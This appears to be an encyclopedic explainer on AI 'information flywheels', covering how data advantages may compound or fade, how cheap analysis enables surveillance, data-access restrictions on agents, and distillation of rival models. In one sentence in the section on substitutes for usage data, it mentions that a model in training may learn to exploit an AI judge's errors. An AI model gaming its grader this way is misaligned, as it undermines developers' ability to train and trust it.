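# Information flywheels in AI: how gains from data and cheap analysis may concentrate power and widen surveillance

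## What the argument says and the terms it uses

An information flywheel is a claimed self-reinforcing cycle in how companies and governments use artificial intelligence (AI). AI systems improve when their developers have more data, and they also make large stores of data cheap to analyse. Both effects give a reason to collect more data, which makes better systems and further analysis possible. The term comes from engineering, where a flywheel is a heavy wheel that stores the energy of every push. By analogy, an early lead in data would keep growing with little extra effort. People who find the argument convincing expect power to concentrate among those who hold the data, at the expense of competitors and of everybody's privacy.

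Economists, privacy scholars and AI researchers have each argued for parts of this. Put together, the argument has five steps.

1. AI systems get better when their developers train them on more data.
2. AI systems make large stores of data cheap to analyse. Software can go through messages, recordings or footage that nobody would have paid a person to go through.
3. Better systems and cheap analysis both reward further collection. Data that used to cost more to examine than it was worth becomes worth gathering and keeping.
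4. Some organisations can collect far more than others. A large search company sees billions of queries and a tax authority sees every declared income, while a new company sees neither.
5. Data holders, meaning the companies and state bodies that control access to large stores of data, therefore gain power. They gain it over markets, because rivals cannot match their products; over privacy, because they can find out things that people never chose to tell them; and over opinion, because they can fit messages to the people who receive them.

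The three kinds of power in the last step rest on different premises. Power over markets requires that extra data still helps at the scale where large companies already work. If a rival with a tenth of the data can build a system nearly as good, having more data gives little advantage. The loss of privacy requires much less. A government that runs a mediocre model over twenty years of phone records learns a great deal about its citizens even if the model never improves. Power over opinion requires that knowing more about a person makes it easier to change that person's mind, which none of the earlier steps establishes.

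### The learning loop and the collection incentive

Step 3 combines two mechanisms that people often treat as one, though either can operate without the other. In the learning loop, more users provide more data, which improves the system and attracts more users. The collection incentive is that cheaper analysis makes data more valuable, which leads holders to gather and keep more of it.

Mayer-Schönberger (2025), for example, recounts in *Why Data Should Be Shared* how Google trained its spellchecker some twenty years ago on the typing errors that users made in billions of searches. No competitor had a comparable supply of errors. Better corrections improved the searches, which brought more users and more errors to learn from. Google did not have to collect extra data, since people must type a query to search, and it did not have to know who typed it. Mayer-Schönberger adds that Google now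 handles nine in ten internet searches, though that share alone cannot show how much the spellchecker contributed.

The collection incentive can operate without a learning loop. Suppose a city has 2,000 street cameras and overwrites the footage every thirty days. A month of footage comes to 1.44 million hours, which would take one full-time employee about 720 years to watch, so most of it goes unseen. If the city then buys software that can search the whole archive overnight for a particular van or coat, it has a reason to keep footage for a year and to install more cameras. This is true even if the software never trains on the city's footage and is no better five years later.

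The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2023), in *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying*, distinguishes surveillance from spying. A private detective conducting surveillance reports where a person went and whom they met, while one who is spying reports what was said. The internet made surveillance cheap, but spying still needed a human listener, and Schneier expects AI to remove that limit.

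It is harder to say how strong the incentive to collect data is, and how much of it AI created. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More!*, a 2023 taxonomy of AI privacy risks based on recorded incidents, concludes that there would be little incentive to collect data on the present scale without the promise of AI to sift it. The promise can be enough, because organisations collect a lot of data before they have any use for it. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) describes organisations that do not know what their data is for but keep gathering it for fear of losing their place in the data economy. Mayer-Schönberger cites surveys in which at least 80 percent of the data that companies collect worldwide is never used. So companies were collecting data before they could analyse it all, and a large unread stock already exists. Collecting more data also does not always raise profit. In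 the economic model of *Contracting, Pricing, and Data Collection Under the AI Flywheel Effect*, a firm gains from a product that gathers more usage data only up to a certain level, after which its profit may fall.

### Models, tokens and kinds of data

The AI models now in general use are very large sets of numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training sets these numbers, usually in two stages described in the Stanford report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). In pretraining, the developer gives the model an enormous amount of raw material and a simple exercise, such as filling the gap in "I like ___ sprouts". Nobody has to label the material, because it already contains the answer. In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on examples that suit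 it to a particular task.

Running a model means giving it an input and having it compute an output. This normally leaves the parameters unchanged, so a chatbot improves from its conversations only if the developer stores them, picks out what is useful and trains on it. The learning loop therefore depends on training, but the collection incentive depends only on running a model, so a data holder with an archive can use one that somebody else trained. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its developer has published the trained parameters, anyone with the hardware can run it without the developer's consent.

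Language models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Companies typically sell access to their models by the token (Feldman, Foulds and Pan, 2025, *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*), which makes the cost of reading an archive easy to estimate. A million emails of 150 words each contain 150 million words, or about 200 million tokens, so reading them once costs about 200 times the price of a million tokens, plus the cost of the model's replies.

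What a data holder can do also depends on the kind of data it has. Public web text is a main source for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns grammar, facts and programming languages. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how companies scrape this text from pages that rivals can often scrape too. It also describes how they hire crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, to produce more examples to order. Developers can also pay to license data from its owner. Feldman and colleagues mention one such deal, made in 2024 between Microsoft and the academic publisher Taylor & Francis. Licensed data can cover specialist subjects that the open web treats thinly, and a contract can keep it from competitors.

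The learning loop depends on usage data, which is the record of people's queries, clicks, conversations, corrections and ratings as they use a system. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) gives users' feedback and code fixes as examples. These records teach a model little about the world, but they show where it failed and what people wanted instead, and outsiders seldom have them.

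Personal records are another kind of data. States hold tax files, border crossings and licence registers, while data brokers such as Acxiom and LexisNexis assemble records from many channels and sell them. Commercially available information is the personal data, such as location or browsing records, that anyone can buy in this way, including governments. Personal records are valuable for what a buyer can find out about particular people, and do little to make a language model more fluent. But one store of data can sometimes be used both to improve a model and to find out about people. Bommasani and colleagues cite Clearview AI, which scraped photographs from social media without users' consent to develop facial classification software, then sold the software to police departments.

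### Where the argument came from

The idea that AI improves with more data is older than chatbots. Around 2000, two Microsoft researchers, Banko and Brill, wanted a better grammar checker and had limited time. They could work on cleverer algorithms or give an existing one far more text. In *Scaling to Very Very Large Corpora for Natural Language Disambiguation* (2001), they tried using more text on the narrow task of choosing between words that writers confuse, such as "then" and "than". Well-edited text already contains the right word, so it provides correct examples without anyone having to label them. They trained four learning algorithms on growing samples of up to a billion words, a thousand times more than anyone had used for the problem before, and tested them on text from the Wall Street Journal.

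Accuracy in choosing between "then" and "than" rose from 96.2 to 98.8 percent as the training text grew from a million words to a billion. For "among" and "between", it rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent. Accuracy was still rising at a billion words, and Banko and Brill suggested that researchers might reconsider how they divided their money between algorithms and text.

Their results were less one-sided than the later slogan. The curves were roughly straight on a logarithmic scale, so each tenfold increase in text produced about the same gain. Correct labels mattered too. When the researchers let the system label new text by itself, accuracy rose for a while and then fell back. Users who correct a system's mistakes supply such labels for free, which may be part of why usage data later looked so valuable. *A very very large corpus doesn't always yield reliable estimates* tested the claim differently,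 by tracking how often individual words occur as a collection grows to a billion words. Many of the frequencies stabilized, but some did not.

In March 2009 three Google researchers, Halevy, Norvig and Pereira, argued from experience in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* that simple models with a lot of data beat elaborate models with less. They compared the Brown Corpus, a carefully annotated collection of a million words, with a trillion-word collection that Google had drawn from unfiltered web pages. The web collection was full of errors, but they judged that its size outweighed them. Another example was a program that fills a hole in a photograph with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm did poorly with thousands of pictures to draw on and quite well with millions. The essay also mentions search queries as a source of data. Many of the successes it collects come from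 fields such as translation and speech transcription, where people already produce the needed examples in their ordinary work.

Neither paper said much about who would own the data. Bommasani and colleagues addressed that question in 2021. They expected organisations that already collected data widely to be in a strong position to build large models, and to have an incentive to keep that advantage. They also described how the learning loop and the collection incentive could both operate in one company. Products built on a model, for instance in surveillance or medical diagnosis, may gather data, and the model's developer could write its licences so that it receives this data. They compared this with credit scoring, where lenders who consult the brokers' files also add to them. These were heavily hedged conjectures. They also identified computing power as a second scarce resource that would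 favour the same few organisations.

In business the learning loop is now usually called a "data flywheel". The software engineer Tian Pan writes in *The Data Flywheel Assumption* (2026) that every pitch for an AI product includes a slide about it. The chipmaker NVIDIA's *Data Flywheel* page uses the term for a cycle in which a company keeps improving its AI systems with its own data. The wider argument connects this commercial idea to surveillance. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) pairs the loop of users, data and better products with the observation that control scales once watching is automatic and the people being watched cannot check who is watching them. Feldman and colleagues make the connection through "surveillance capitalism", Shoshana Zuboff's term for a business model that uses records of human behaviour to predict what people will do and then steers them towards profitable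 outcomes. They reason that training data is the main limit on generative AI, so any company that sells generative AI for profit will be pushed towards that model. This follows only if training data is the main limit and the missing data is personal, which much training data is not.

### Three views

People who take the argument seriously disagree about which part matters most. Mayer-Schönberger thinks data advantages compound, because the largest companies attract more customers, who generate more data, and competitors with less data cannot join in. A 2024 Fortune article made a similar case for chatbots, arguing that neither new algorithms nor large budgets had given any company a lasting lead. Others think data advantages fade, because returns to data (how much a system improves for a given increase in data) diminish and rivals find substitutes. Pan has a more basic doubt, that most teams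 that believe they have a flywheel have only "a log file". Schneier's concern suggests a third view, that the greater danger is cheap analysis of existing data, whichever company leads the market.

Whether the gains from data compound or fade depends mainly on how much additional usage data still improves AI systems, and whether a competitor can get the same improvement some other way. The view that stresses cheap analysis depends on what a model can work out from scattered data about people. This includes attribute inference, which means deducing facts that a person did not state, such as home town or income, and deanonymisation, which means linking a nameless record or account to its owner. The claim about power over opinion depends on whether microtargeting, which means fitting a message to what is known about its recipient, persuades people better than a good message sent to everyone.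 When a state holds the data, it matters whether surveillance helps a government stay in power, and whether governments that stay in power this way then build more surveillance.

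## The case that data advantages compound

Mayer-Schönberger calls the learning loop the "feedback effect" and thinks AI is strengthening it. The big internet platforms start with plenty of data and computing power, and investors are eager to fund whatever else they need. He notes that six companies (Alphabet, Netflix, Meta, Apple, Amazon and Microsoft) account for almost half of the world's internet traffic. But traffic is only a rough measure of useful data. Netflix presumably makes the list because films use a lot of bandwidth, and it learns little when someone streams a two-hour film except that they watched to the end.

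He thinks that if authorities split up Meta, another large platform would take its place, because the market would still reward whoever can collect and use the most data. On this view, a strong enough learning loop concentrates markets even if no company misbehaves.

### A simple model of the learning loop

Suppose two companies offer similar AI assistants and one has 10 percent more users. What happens to that lead depends on three numbers:

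- *a* is the percentage by which an assistant's quality rises when its developer has 1 percent more data.
- *b* is the percentage by which its users increase when quality rises by 1 percent.
- *c* is the percentage by which its data increases when it has 1 percent more users.

The leader's extra 10 percent of users give it 10 × *c* percent more data. That makes its assistant 10 × *c* × *a* percent better, which attracts 10 × *c* × *a* × *b* percent more users. The loop gain, *g* = *abc*, is the share of the initial lead that comes back after one turn. The new users supply data too, so a second turn brings back *g*² of the initial lead, a third *g*³, and so on. If the original source of the lead lasts (say, a contract to preinstall the assistant on phones), then for any *g* below one the total is

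final lead = initial lead × (1 + *g* + *g*² + ...) = initial lead / (1 − *g*)

With *a* = 0.1, *b* = 2 and *c* = 1, the loop gain is 0.2. The 10 percent lead adds 2 points on the first turn of the loop, then 0.4, then 0.08, and settles at 12.5 percent. With *a* = 0.4, *b* = 2.5 and *c* = 1, the loop gain is 1. Each turn adds another 10 points, so the lead grows from 10 percent to 20 to 30 and never settles. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real market, and multiplying percentages this way works only when the changes are small.

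Changes in loop gain matter most when the gain is close to one. A loop gain of 0.5 turns the 10 percent lead into 20 percent, 0.8 turns it into 50 percent, and 0.9 turns it into 100 percent. Two people who agree that the learning loop exists can therefore expect very different markets even if they differ only modestly about its strength.

Power can still concentrate when returns to data diminish, as long as users notice small differences in quality and switch to the better product. In the second case, doubling the data improves quality by about 32 percent, and the next 32 percent takes another doubling, which requires twice as many new records as the first. Each extra record helps less than the one before, but the loop gain is still one because users respond so strongly to quality.

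It is unclear whether they do. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe a ranking based on people's comparisons of two chatbots' answers, made without knowing which model wrote which. In November 2024, OpenAI's best model would have beaten Google's in only about 55 percent of these comparisons. Google and Anthropic had each briefly ranked first earlier that year, yet OpenAI kept a large lead in users and revenue, which Korinek and Vipra attribute to its early start. If so, *b* was probably small, and OpenAI's lead came more from habit and reputation than from the learning loop.

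The value of *c* depends on the product. In *Feedback loops and competitive advantage*, Hagiu (2024) considers naturally strong loops rare. Google's search engine and Spotify have strong loops because what people click on or skip shows clearly what they wanted. Credit scoring has a weak loop because a lender may wait years to learn whether it was right about a borrower. Chatbot developers have had to build their own signals by asking users to rate an answer or choose between two. Researchers can measure the remaining quantity, *a*, by training systems on different amounts of usage data.

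### When a small lead becomes a monopoly

The simple model assumes that the rival does not try to improve. In *Competing with Big Data*, Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) instead let two companies choose how much to invest in quality. They find that the market nearly always tips, meaning that one company ends up with all or almost all of the demand.

In their model the companies take turns to invest. Users pay nothing, and each company's revenue is proportional to its share of users, as it might be with advertising. If one product is better by Δ, its share of the market is (1 + Δ)/2, so equal products split the market and a quality lead of 1 captures all of it. Improving a product by *x* costs

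γ*x*²/2 + α*x*(1 − *D*)

where *D* is the company's market share in the previous period, γ measures how hard innovation is and α measures how much user data helps. The second term is where data comes in. It disappears for a company that had the whole market and is largest for one that had no users. With γ = 1 and α = 0.5, an improvement of 0.2 costs 0.04 for a company with 80 percent of the market and 0.10 for a company with 20 percent. The smaller company pays two and a half times as much for the same progress.

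Prüfer and Schottmüller prove that the range of starting positions from which neither company ever takes the whole market shrinks exponentially as the number of periods grows. With the values just used and 40 periods, their formula puts at most about 1 percent of starting positions in that range. If the game has no end, one company eventually dominates from almost any starting position and stays dominant. A leader that cares enough about future profits pushes its rival out completely and then stops improving the product. It still collects data, but only to deter the rival, which doesn't try to take users because it knows the leader could use the data to win them back cheaply.

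How fast the market tips depends heavily on α. If user data matters a tenth as much (α = 0.05), the same formula implies that up to 61 percent of starting positions have not tipped after 40 periods. The market still tips eventually, but that may take longer than any one technology lasts.

The result also requires that the leader's data stay exclusive. Prüfer and Schottmüller contrast this with aircraft manufacturing, where a rival can hire the engineers who know how to build a plane cheaply, whereas hiring a search engine's programmers does not give a rival the search records. The result also requires that quality have no ceiling, because otherwise the leader would eventually stop improving and the follower would catch up. A spellchecker, Mayer-Schönberger's example, cannot do better than correct every error, so the theory fits it less well than it fits a general assistant.

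*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* applies similar reasoning to AI developers and concludes that market concentration depends on how fast they turn usage into training data relative to how fast that data goes stale as people's requests change. When this ratio is low, early leads fade and several companies coexist. Above a critical threshold, the leader's advantage grows until it has a monopoly. Early language models learned mostly from fixed public text, which would have kept the ratio low, but the paper suggests that growing reliance on users' feedback could push the industry over the threshold.

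The condition for monopoly multiplies much the same quantities as *g* = *abc*. In the paper's calibration, customers' response to better models is 1.875 and the response of model capability to data is 0.845. The second figure is more than twice the higher value of *a* in the illustration above. It rests on generous assumptions, including that a model's economic value grows faster than its inputs and that everything other than computing power counts as data, even what the paper calls "algorithmic overhead".

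The arithmetic also contradicts the paper's premise that its calibration lies below the threshold, where four equal companies coexist. The only other factor on the left of the paper's inequality equals one in a steady state, so the left side is about 1.58, while the right side is 0.6. By that condition, the baseline market is already heading for monopoly. The 0.6 is also a penalty on companies that fall behind, which would seem to drive competitors apart rather than hold them together. A threshold of some kind is plausible, since the simple model has one at *g* = 1, but this calibration gives little reason to place real AI companies above or below it.

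### Learning across users and about one user

Usage data can improve a product for everybody or for one person, with different effects on competition. *Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) illustrates the difference with two Google products. Google Maps learns across users, because data from each driver's phone helps predict traffic for the others. The Nest thermostat learns about one user and gets better at heating that user's home, but this doesn't improve it for other users.

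In an article for the consultancy Oxera (2021), the two economists write that a company has a data network effect only if what it learns from some customers improves its service to others. Learning about one user creates a switching cost instead, because the longer someone has used the thermostat, the more they give up by replacing it.

In Hagiu and Wright's model, the same conditions decide which company wins whether it learns from all its users together or about one user at a time, but the winner earns less in the second case. Customers who can see that they are about to become dependent on a product want it to have a strong rival later, so the winner has to offer them a better price. This assumes that customers have a lot of foresight. Somebody who signs up for a free assistant probably isn't thinking about how hard it will be to leave in two years, and without that foresight the winner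 faces much less pressure to offer a better price.

An assistant with memory can learn in both ways. Suppose that over a year it has learned a user's allergies, her children's names and how she likes her emails to sound. A rival with a slightly better model would lack this information and might give her worse answers for weeks. Memory therefore makes existing users less likely to switch to a better rival. This effect alone protects a lead but doesn't enlarge it, because new users still compare the two products on their merits.

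If the developer also trains on its users' conversations, the two kinds of learning reinforce each other. A new user who expects to become attached to whichever assistant she picks has a reason to pick the one that most other people will use, because their data will improve it. Hagiu and Wright show that this can happen even when the product is free and nothing prevents people from leaving. They think Google's search engine probably benefits from it, although users can easily switch to Bing.

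Hagiu points out that a company's customised version of ChatGPT gets better as its employees use it, but that nothing learned there improves the general model. This makes business customers hard for competitors to win over. Switching to a competitor such as Anthropic's Claude might require the old provider to hand over its activity logs, which contain the provider's data as well as the customer's.

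Hagiu and Wright's work only partly supports the case that data advantages compound. In their model, an entrant with less data can still overtake the incumbent if it will eventually get more value from the data it collects, because it can then afford to charge less at the start. In Boston University's *When Data Can Give You a Competitive Edge—and When It Can't*, Hagiu calls the belief that customer data gives companies an unbeatable advantage "usually wrong".

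### Better data as well as more data

The usual evidence for diminishing returns comes from studies of how a single system improves with more data. In *Competing Bandits*, Aridor, Mansour and colleagues (2020) object that this evidence ignores competition, in which a company's current users determine what data it will have later.

The title refers to the multi-armed bandit, a standard problem about a gambler facing several slot machines without knowing which pays best. Trying an unfamiliar machine may waste a coin, but it is the only way for the gambler to learn how well that machine pays. A search engine has the same problem when it decides whether to show an untested page near the top of its results. A "greedy" company always shows whatever has done best so far, while a company that explores gives some users worse results to learn which pages are better.

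Aridor and colleagues simulated two companies choosing among the same set of options. Users arrived one by one and went to the company with the better recent record, and each company learned only from its own users. When both companies opened at the same time, a company that tried new options lost users while its results were poor. That left it with less data to improve from, and it could enter what the researchers call a "death spiral". The greedy strategy, which always picks the option that has looked best so far, often won, even though it usually learns poorly in the long run.

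In the simulations, a company that opened first could explore without losing users to a rival. By the time the rival arrived, the incumbent had more data and better data, covering options that a greedy company would never have tried. It also had an established reputation, so the researchers ran further simulations to separate the two advantages. Either one alone gave the incumbent a significant lead. Data mattered more than reputation when the incumbent used one of the more advanced exploration methods, and even a small head start in data produced a large difference in eventual market share.

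This simulation is probably the best theoretical support for the claim that small data advantages grow, because it models the learning itself instead of assuming that more data lowers costs. But much of the amplification comes from how the users behave. If everyone goes to the company with the better score, however narrow the difference, then *b* is enormous. When enough users chose at random, the better learning methods prevailed. Real users are somewhere in between, since many people use whichever assistant their employer bought. The simulated companies also do not set prices or react to each other, and the machines' payoffs never change.

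In Prüfer and Schottmüller's *Competing with Big Data*, the leader stops innovating once its position is safe. In the simulations in *Competing Bandits*, however, a safe position lets the leader experiment, and users are better off with an established leader than with two companies that start together. Mayer-Schönberger sides with Prüfer and Schottmüller, citing the economist Ufuk Akcigit's finding that once companies dominate, they often lose interest in innovation and concentrate on protecting their market share.

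### Data that serves several products

A company can use data from its product in one market to improve its product in another. Prüfer and Schottmüller call such markets connected. They expect a domino effect, in which a company that dominates one market uses its data to take over the next, even if traditional companies already serve it.

The simple model can show this too. Suppose a company runs a search engine and an assistant, and a lead in either product adds 0.3 times its size to the lead in that product and the same amount to the lead in the other. Without the connection between products, a 10 percent lead in search would grow to about 14.3 percent. With it, the lead in search grows to 17.5 percent, and the assistant, which started level with its rival, ends up 7.5 percent ahead because of the company's initial lead in search.

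Radsch (2026) makes roughly this complaint in *Layered Data, Layered Power*. She works at the Open Markets Institute, a think tank that campaigns against monopolies. Competition authorities usually examine one market at a time, while AI developers combine data from many. The kinds of data she discusses include companies' own data, licensed data, public web content and synthetic data, which AI systems generate. A rival may match a large company in one of these, but Radsch argues that the combination is much harder to match and that each kind of data makes the others more useful.

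Google is her main example. It has 15 services with more than 500 million users each. People upload over 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, often with descriptions and transcripts that make the videos good training material. Google trains its own models on YouTube videos but has told other companies that doing so would violate YouTube's terms of service.

Radsch also considers who sets the terms of access to data. She reports that many large platforms rewrote their terms of service so that they could train AI on what users post, often without explicitly telling users and typically with training switched on by default. In the simple model, this raises a company's own *c*. The company can also lower a rival's *c* by refusing it access to data. *Layered Data, Layered Power* is a conceptual paper, however, and does not estimate how much YouTube or anything else improves Google's models.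 It shows that large companies can reuse data in many ways, which makes a high loop gain possible, but it does not show that any company has one.

Korinek and Vipra reach the same conclusion more cautiously by looking at costs. A developer pays for pretraining once and comparatively little for each later use of the model, so the largest developers can spread the expense over the most customers. The same model can also edit text, check code and plan holidays, so its developer can enter many markets without starting again. They expected high-quality public text to run out soon, which would make private stores of emails, photographs and documents more valuable and give AI developers a reason to merge with the companies that own them. They also mention synthetic data as a way round the shortage that substitutes computing power for data. These arguments describe a future tendency toward concentration,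 and the market they observed in 2024 was still fiercely competitive.

### Data holders close access

Theories of tipping depend on data staying exclusive, and data holders have been restricting access to theirs. Korinek and Vipra cite a 2024 count in which 79 percent of news sites in the United States blocked the programs that OpenAI uses to copy web pages. Other holders sold access. According to Radsch, the discussion site Reddit made deals worth $60 million with both Google and OpenAI, and also demanded that Microsoft pay.

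Those disputes were mainly about training. Since 2025 the argument has increasingly been about agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for a user and often need to read that person's messages or files to do so. Battelle (2026), in *Whose Data Is It, Anyway?*, collects several examples:

- In June 2025 Salesforce stopped other companies' AI systems from collecting data from Slack, its workplace messaging service.
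- In autumn 2026 Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's AI assistant, from its online shop.
- In November 2026 Apple changed the process by which agents reach data on its customers' devices.
- In the first week of December 2026 LinkedIn stopped letting users download the email addresses, job titles and employers of their own contacts.

Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who distinguishes training data from input data, which a finished system reads to do its job. In his account, training data mainly affects whether a company can enter a market, while input data more directly affects the cost and quality of products already there. Most of these restrictions concern input data. An agent that cannot open a user's messages is a worse product however well its developer trained it, so it attracts fewer users and collects less usage data. The company that holds the data therefore gains an advantage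 over its rivals even if it learns nothing from its own users.

Google's new rule affects the most people. Google announced on 24 November 2026 that from 1 February 2027, AI agents must reach Gmail, Drive, Calendar and its other Workspace applications through its own servers. According to Smith (2026), in *Google Will Make AI Agents Use Its Workspace MCP Servers*, an agent using the Gmail server can search a user's mail, read conversations, file messages and write a draft. It cannot send the draft, reply or forward anything, because Google reserves those functions for partners. The Information's *Google Tightens Its Grip on Gmail Data* reported a backlash from business customers and developers.

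Google says the rule protects users' data and prevents automated misuse. That reason is not obviously a pretext, since Battelle also describes a growing wave of hacking and phishing that began in October. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Google Puts a Toll Gate on AI Agents*, sees the rule as an opening bid in a negotiation over who gets paid. From April 2027, Google will charge the largest agents 10 to 50 cents per thousand requests. At the higher price, an agent that made 200 requests a day for one user would cost its developer about $3 a month in fees. A well-funded competitor could afford that, so the ban on sending mail may be the bigger obstacle.

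## The case that data advantages fade

Economists who doubt that data entrenches AI companies mostly accept that the learning loop exists. One of them, Varian, was Google's chief economist when he wrote *Artificial Intelligence, Economics, and Industrial Organization* (2019), so his employer had a stake in the question. He objects to the term "data network effect". A network effect, such as a telephone becoming more valuable as more people can be called on it, arises more or less automatically. Varian compares learning from data to learning by doing, in which a company gets better at making something by making a lot of it. By a rough rule of thumb, unit costs fall by 10 to 25 percent each time output doubles, but only if the company works at it. Similarly, a company gains nothing from data it collects but doesn't use, and in Varian's experience most companies were short of people who could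 analyse it.

A company with good analysts benefits from the loop just as much under the new name, but the change does suggest that a rival with less data and better people could keep up. Varian finds some evidence for this in the ImageNet competition, where researchers built systems to recognise what was in a photograph. The winners' error rate fell for several years while the number of training images stayed the same, so the progress must have come from better algorithms, hardware and expertise.

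### Diminishing returns

Varian also argues that data has decreasing returns, like other things a company uses in production. His example is a system that learns to tell dog breeds apart, which gains less from each further batch of photographs. Researchers describe this pattern with scaling laws, which are equations fitted to the results of training models on different amounts of data. A common form is

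error = floor + B/D^β

where *D* is the amount of data, *B* sets the size of the data term and β sets how fast that term shrinks. The floor is the error that no amount of data removes, for instance because nobody can be sure which word a writer will choose next.

With β = 0.3, doubling *D* cuts the data term by about 19 percent. Suppose the floor is 5 percent and the data term starts at 10 percentage points. The first three doublings lower the error from 15 percent to 13.1, 11.6 and then 10.4 percent, gains of 1.9, 1.5 and 1.2 points. Halving the data term takes about ten times as much data.

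Suppose a leader has ten times as much data as its rival, and their error rates are 10 and 15 percent. If both companies increase their data a hundredfold, the leader still has ten times as much, but the error rates fall to 6.3 and 7.5 percent. The gap shrinks from 5 points to about 1.25. In the loop gain model, *a* falls as data accumulates. The error floor also limits quality, whereas Prüfer and Schottmüller's tipping result assumes that quality has no upper limit.

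Aridor and colleagues argue, against Varian and others, that such evidence ignores competition. If everyone picks the better product, a 1.3-point lead wins as many customers as a 5-point lead.

An average error rate can also hide the cases where extra data helps most. Suppose one search engine has records of a billion queries and another has 10 million. A question that makes up one query in a million appears 1,000 times in the first set and ten times in the second. Both search engines have plenty of data on common questions, but the second has very little on this one. Rare questions together may be a large share of what people ask. This objection probably applies more to a search engine that relies on click records than to a language model, which can often answer a question that none of its users has asked before.

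### Lower error and usefulness

A fall in error does not necessarily make a product proportionally more useful. Scaling laws for language models usually describe error in predicting the next token, which is only loosely related to how well a model drafts a contract. Even when researchers measure error on the task itself, the value of reducing it depends on the task. If a dictation program makes one mistake per hundred words instead of two, the user still has to proofread everything.

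On long tasks, however, small gains in accuracy can make a large difference. An agent that must get a hundred steps right, with a 2 percent chance of failing at each, completes the task about 13 percent of the time. Cutting the failure rate per step to 1 percent raises that to about 37 percent. So the argument that customers stop noticing improvements is weaker for agents than for the image recognition services Varian discussed. Those services were already so accurate that he was unsure how much customers would value further gains, and the major providers all charged about a tenth of a cent per image.

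People may only slightly prefer a much more expensive chatbot to a cheaper one. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that human voters preferred OpenAI's GPT-5 to the smaller and cheaper GPT-5 mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the small models do considerably worse on some tests, especially those that require a lot of knowledge.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

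In *Contested Ground*, Asoni, Farronato and two colleagues (2025) make the sceptical case about data advantages in generative AI. Three of the four work at Charles River Associates, an economic consultancy, and have advised technology companies on competition cases, including Microsoft on its partnership with OpenAI. The fourth, a Harvard economist, joined an advisory council at Anthropic after the research.

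Some researchers argue that three things helped a few companies dominate search and social media: users attracted other users, the services were free, and data from users improved them. They find all three weak or absent in generative AI. Most people use a chatbot alone, so they gain nothing directly when others join. Running a model costs enough that developers charge for the better ones, which lets a newcomer compete on price. Conversations are also harder to learn from than clicks on search results.

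Asoni and colleagues warn that feedback loops could return if developers rely more on private data to fine-tune or personalise their products. Agents may already be making usage data more informative, because the programs they write either pass or fail their tests.

One survey suggests that organisations avoid depending on one supplier. Of 281 respondents whose organisations used generative AI, 80 percent reported using more than one underlying model and 38 percent reported four or more. If customers divide their work this way, no single developer sees all of it. But the survey went to the mailing list of a Harvard institute for digital business, and only 0.5 percent of recipients responded, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. It also covers organisations, whereas people using AI at home may be happy with one assistant.

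### Substitutes for usage data

A company without many users may be able to improve its product in other ways. Varian recounts that Google had no expertise and no data when it started work on speech recognition. It hired experts, who suggested a telephone directory that people could use by voice. Callers said the name and address of a business, and over millions of requests the system learned from what they did with the number it offered. A start-up could try the same thing, though it would find it harder to attract millions of callers.

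Synthetic data is one of several substitutes for user data that require no users. A program can make many training examples from one labelled photograph by shifting, rotating or rescaling it. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely from games it played against itself. For text, a developer can have a model reword existing passages. A forum comment titled *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists this among current training techniques and reports that it works better than repeating the same text. However, a reworded passage contains no new facts, and Asoni and colleagues note that repeated training on AI output can amplify errors.

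Developers can also train a model on tasks whose answers a program can check. Suppose a developer has 10,000 mathematics problems with known answers. The model attempts each problem 16 times, a program marks the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make correct attempts more likely. For programming tasks, the program runs the code to test whether it works. The developer needs problems and computing power but no customers. Fixed marking rules also avoid relying on a second AI model as a judge, whose errors the model in training might learn to exploit. But no program can reliably mark a letter of condolence for tact, so users' reactions remain valuable for such tasks.

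Developers can pay people for that kind of judgement. Varian mentions Mechanical Turk, a service for hiring crowdworkers to label data. Developers now also hire doctors, lawyers and programmers to write good answers and criticise bad ones. If each expert answer cost $100, 100,000 of them would cost $10 million, a serious expense for a start-up but a minor one for a leading developer. Experts may also fail to anticipate what ordinary users want or how they will ask for it.

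Developers can also license archives, though these seldom show where a particular product went wrong. Varian points out that companies usually license data for specific uses rather than sell it outright. An archive's owner can supply several developers this way because data is nonrival, meaning that one company's use leaves no less for others. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2018) argues that sharing data between firms could therefore bring large social gains, even after accounting for privacy.

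Because data is nonrival, Reddit could license its discussions to every developer and still have them all, but it can also turn a developer away. Google has no obvious reason to license its search records to a competing search engine at a price the competitor could afford. The substitutes that matter most for competition are therefore those a company can use without a rival's consent.

### Training on a stronger model's outputs

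A developer can also learn from a rival's stronger model, a practice usually called distillation. The developer sends that model a large number of prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If usage data improved the rival's model, the answers reflect some of that improvement, so the developer benefits from the data without having the users.

Distilling a model takes a modest amount of text. Epoch AI estimates that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that works through problems step by step, into smaller models. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of training on the outputs of its Claude models, and Epoch AI thinks that one of them, MiniMax, may have obtained about 100 billion tokens. Google has also complained, and Fast Company Middle East reports an allegation that someone prompted Google's Gemini model more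 than 100,000 times to find out how it reasons.

Small copies lose a lot of ability. On AIME, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 percent, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. After comparing several such cases, Epoch AI guesses that distillation can reduce the computing power a follower needs by a factor of several, but probably not by a factor of ten, though it calls its evidence patchy.

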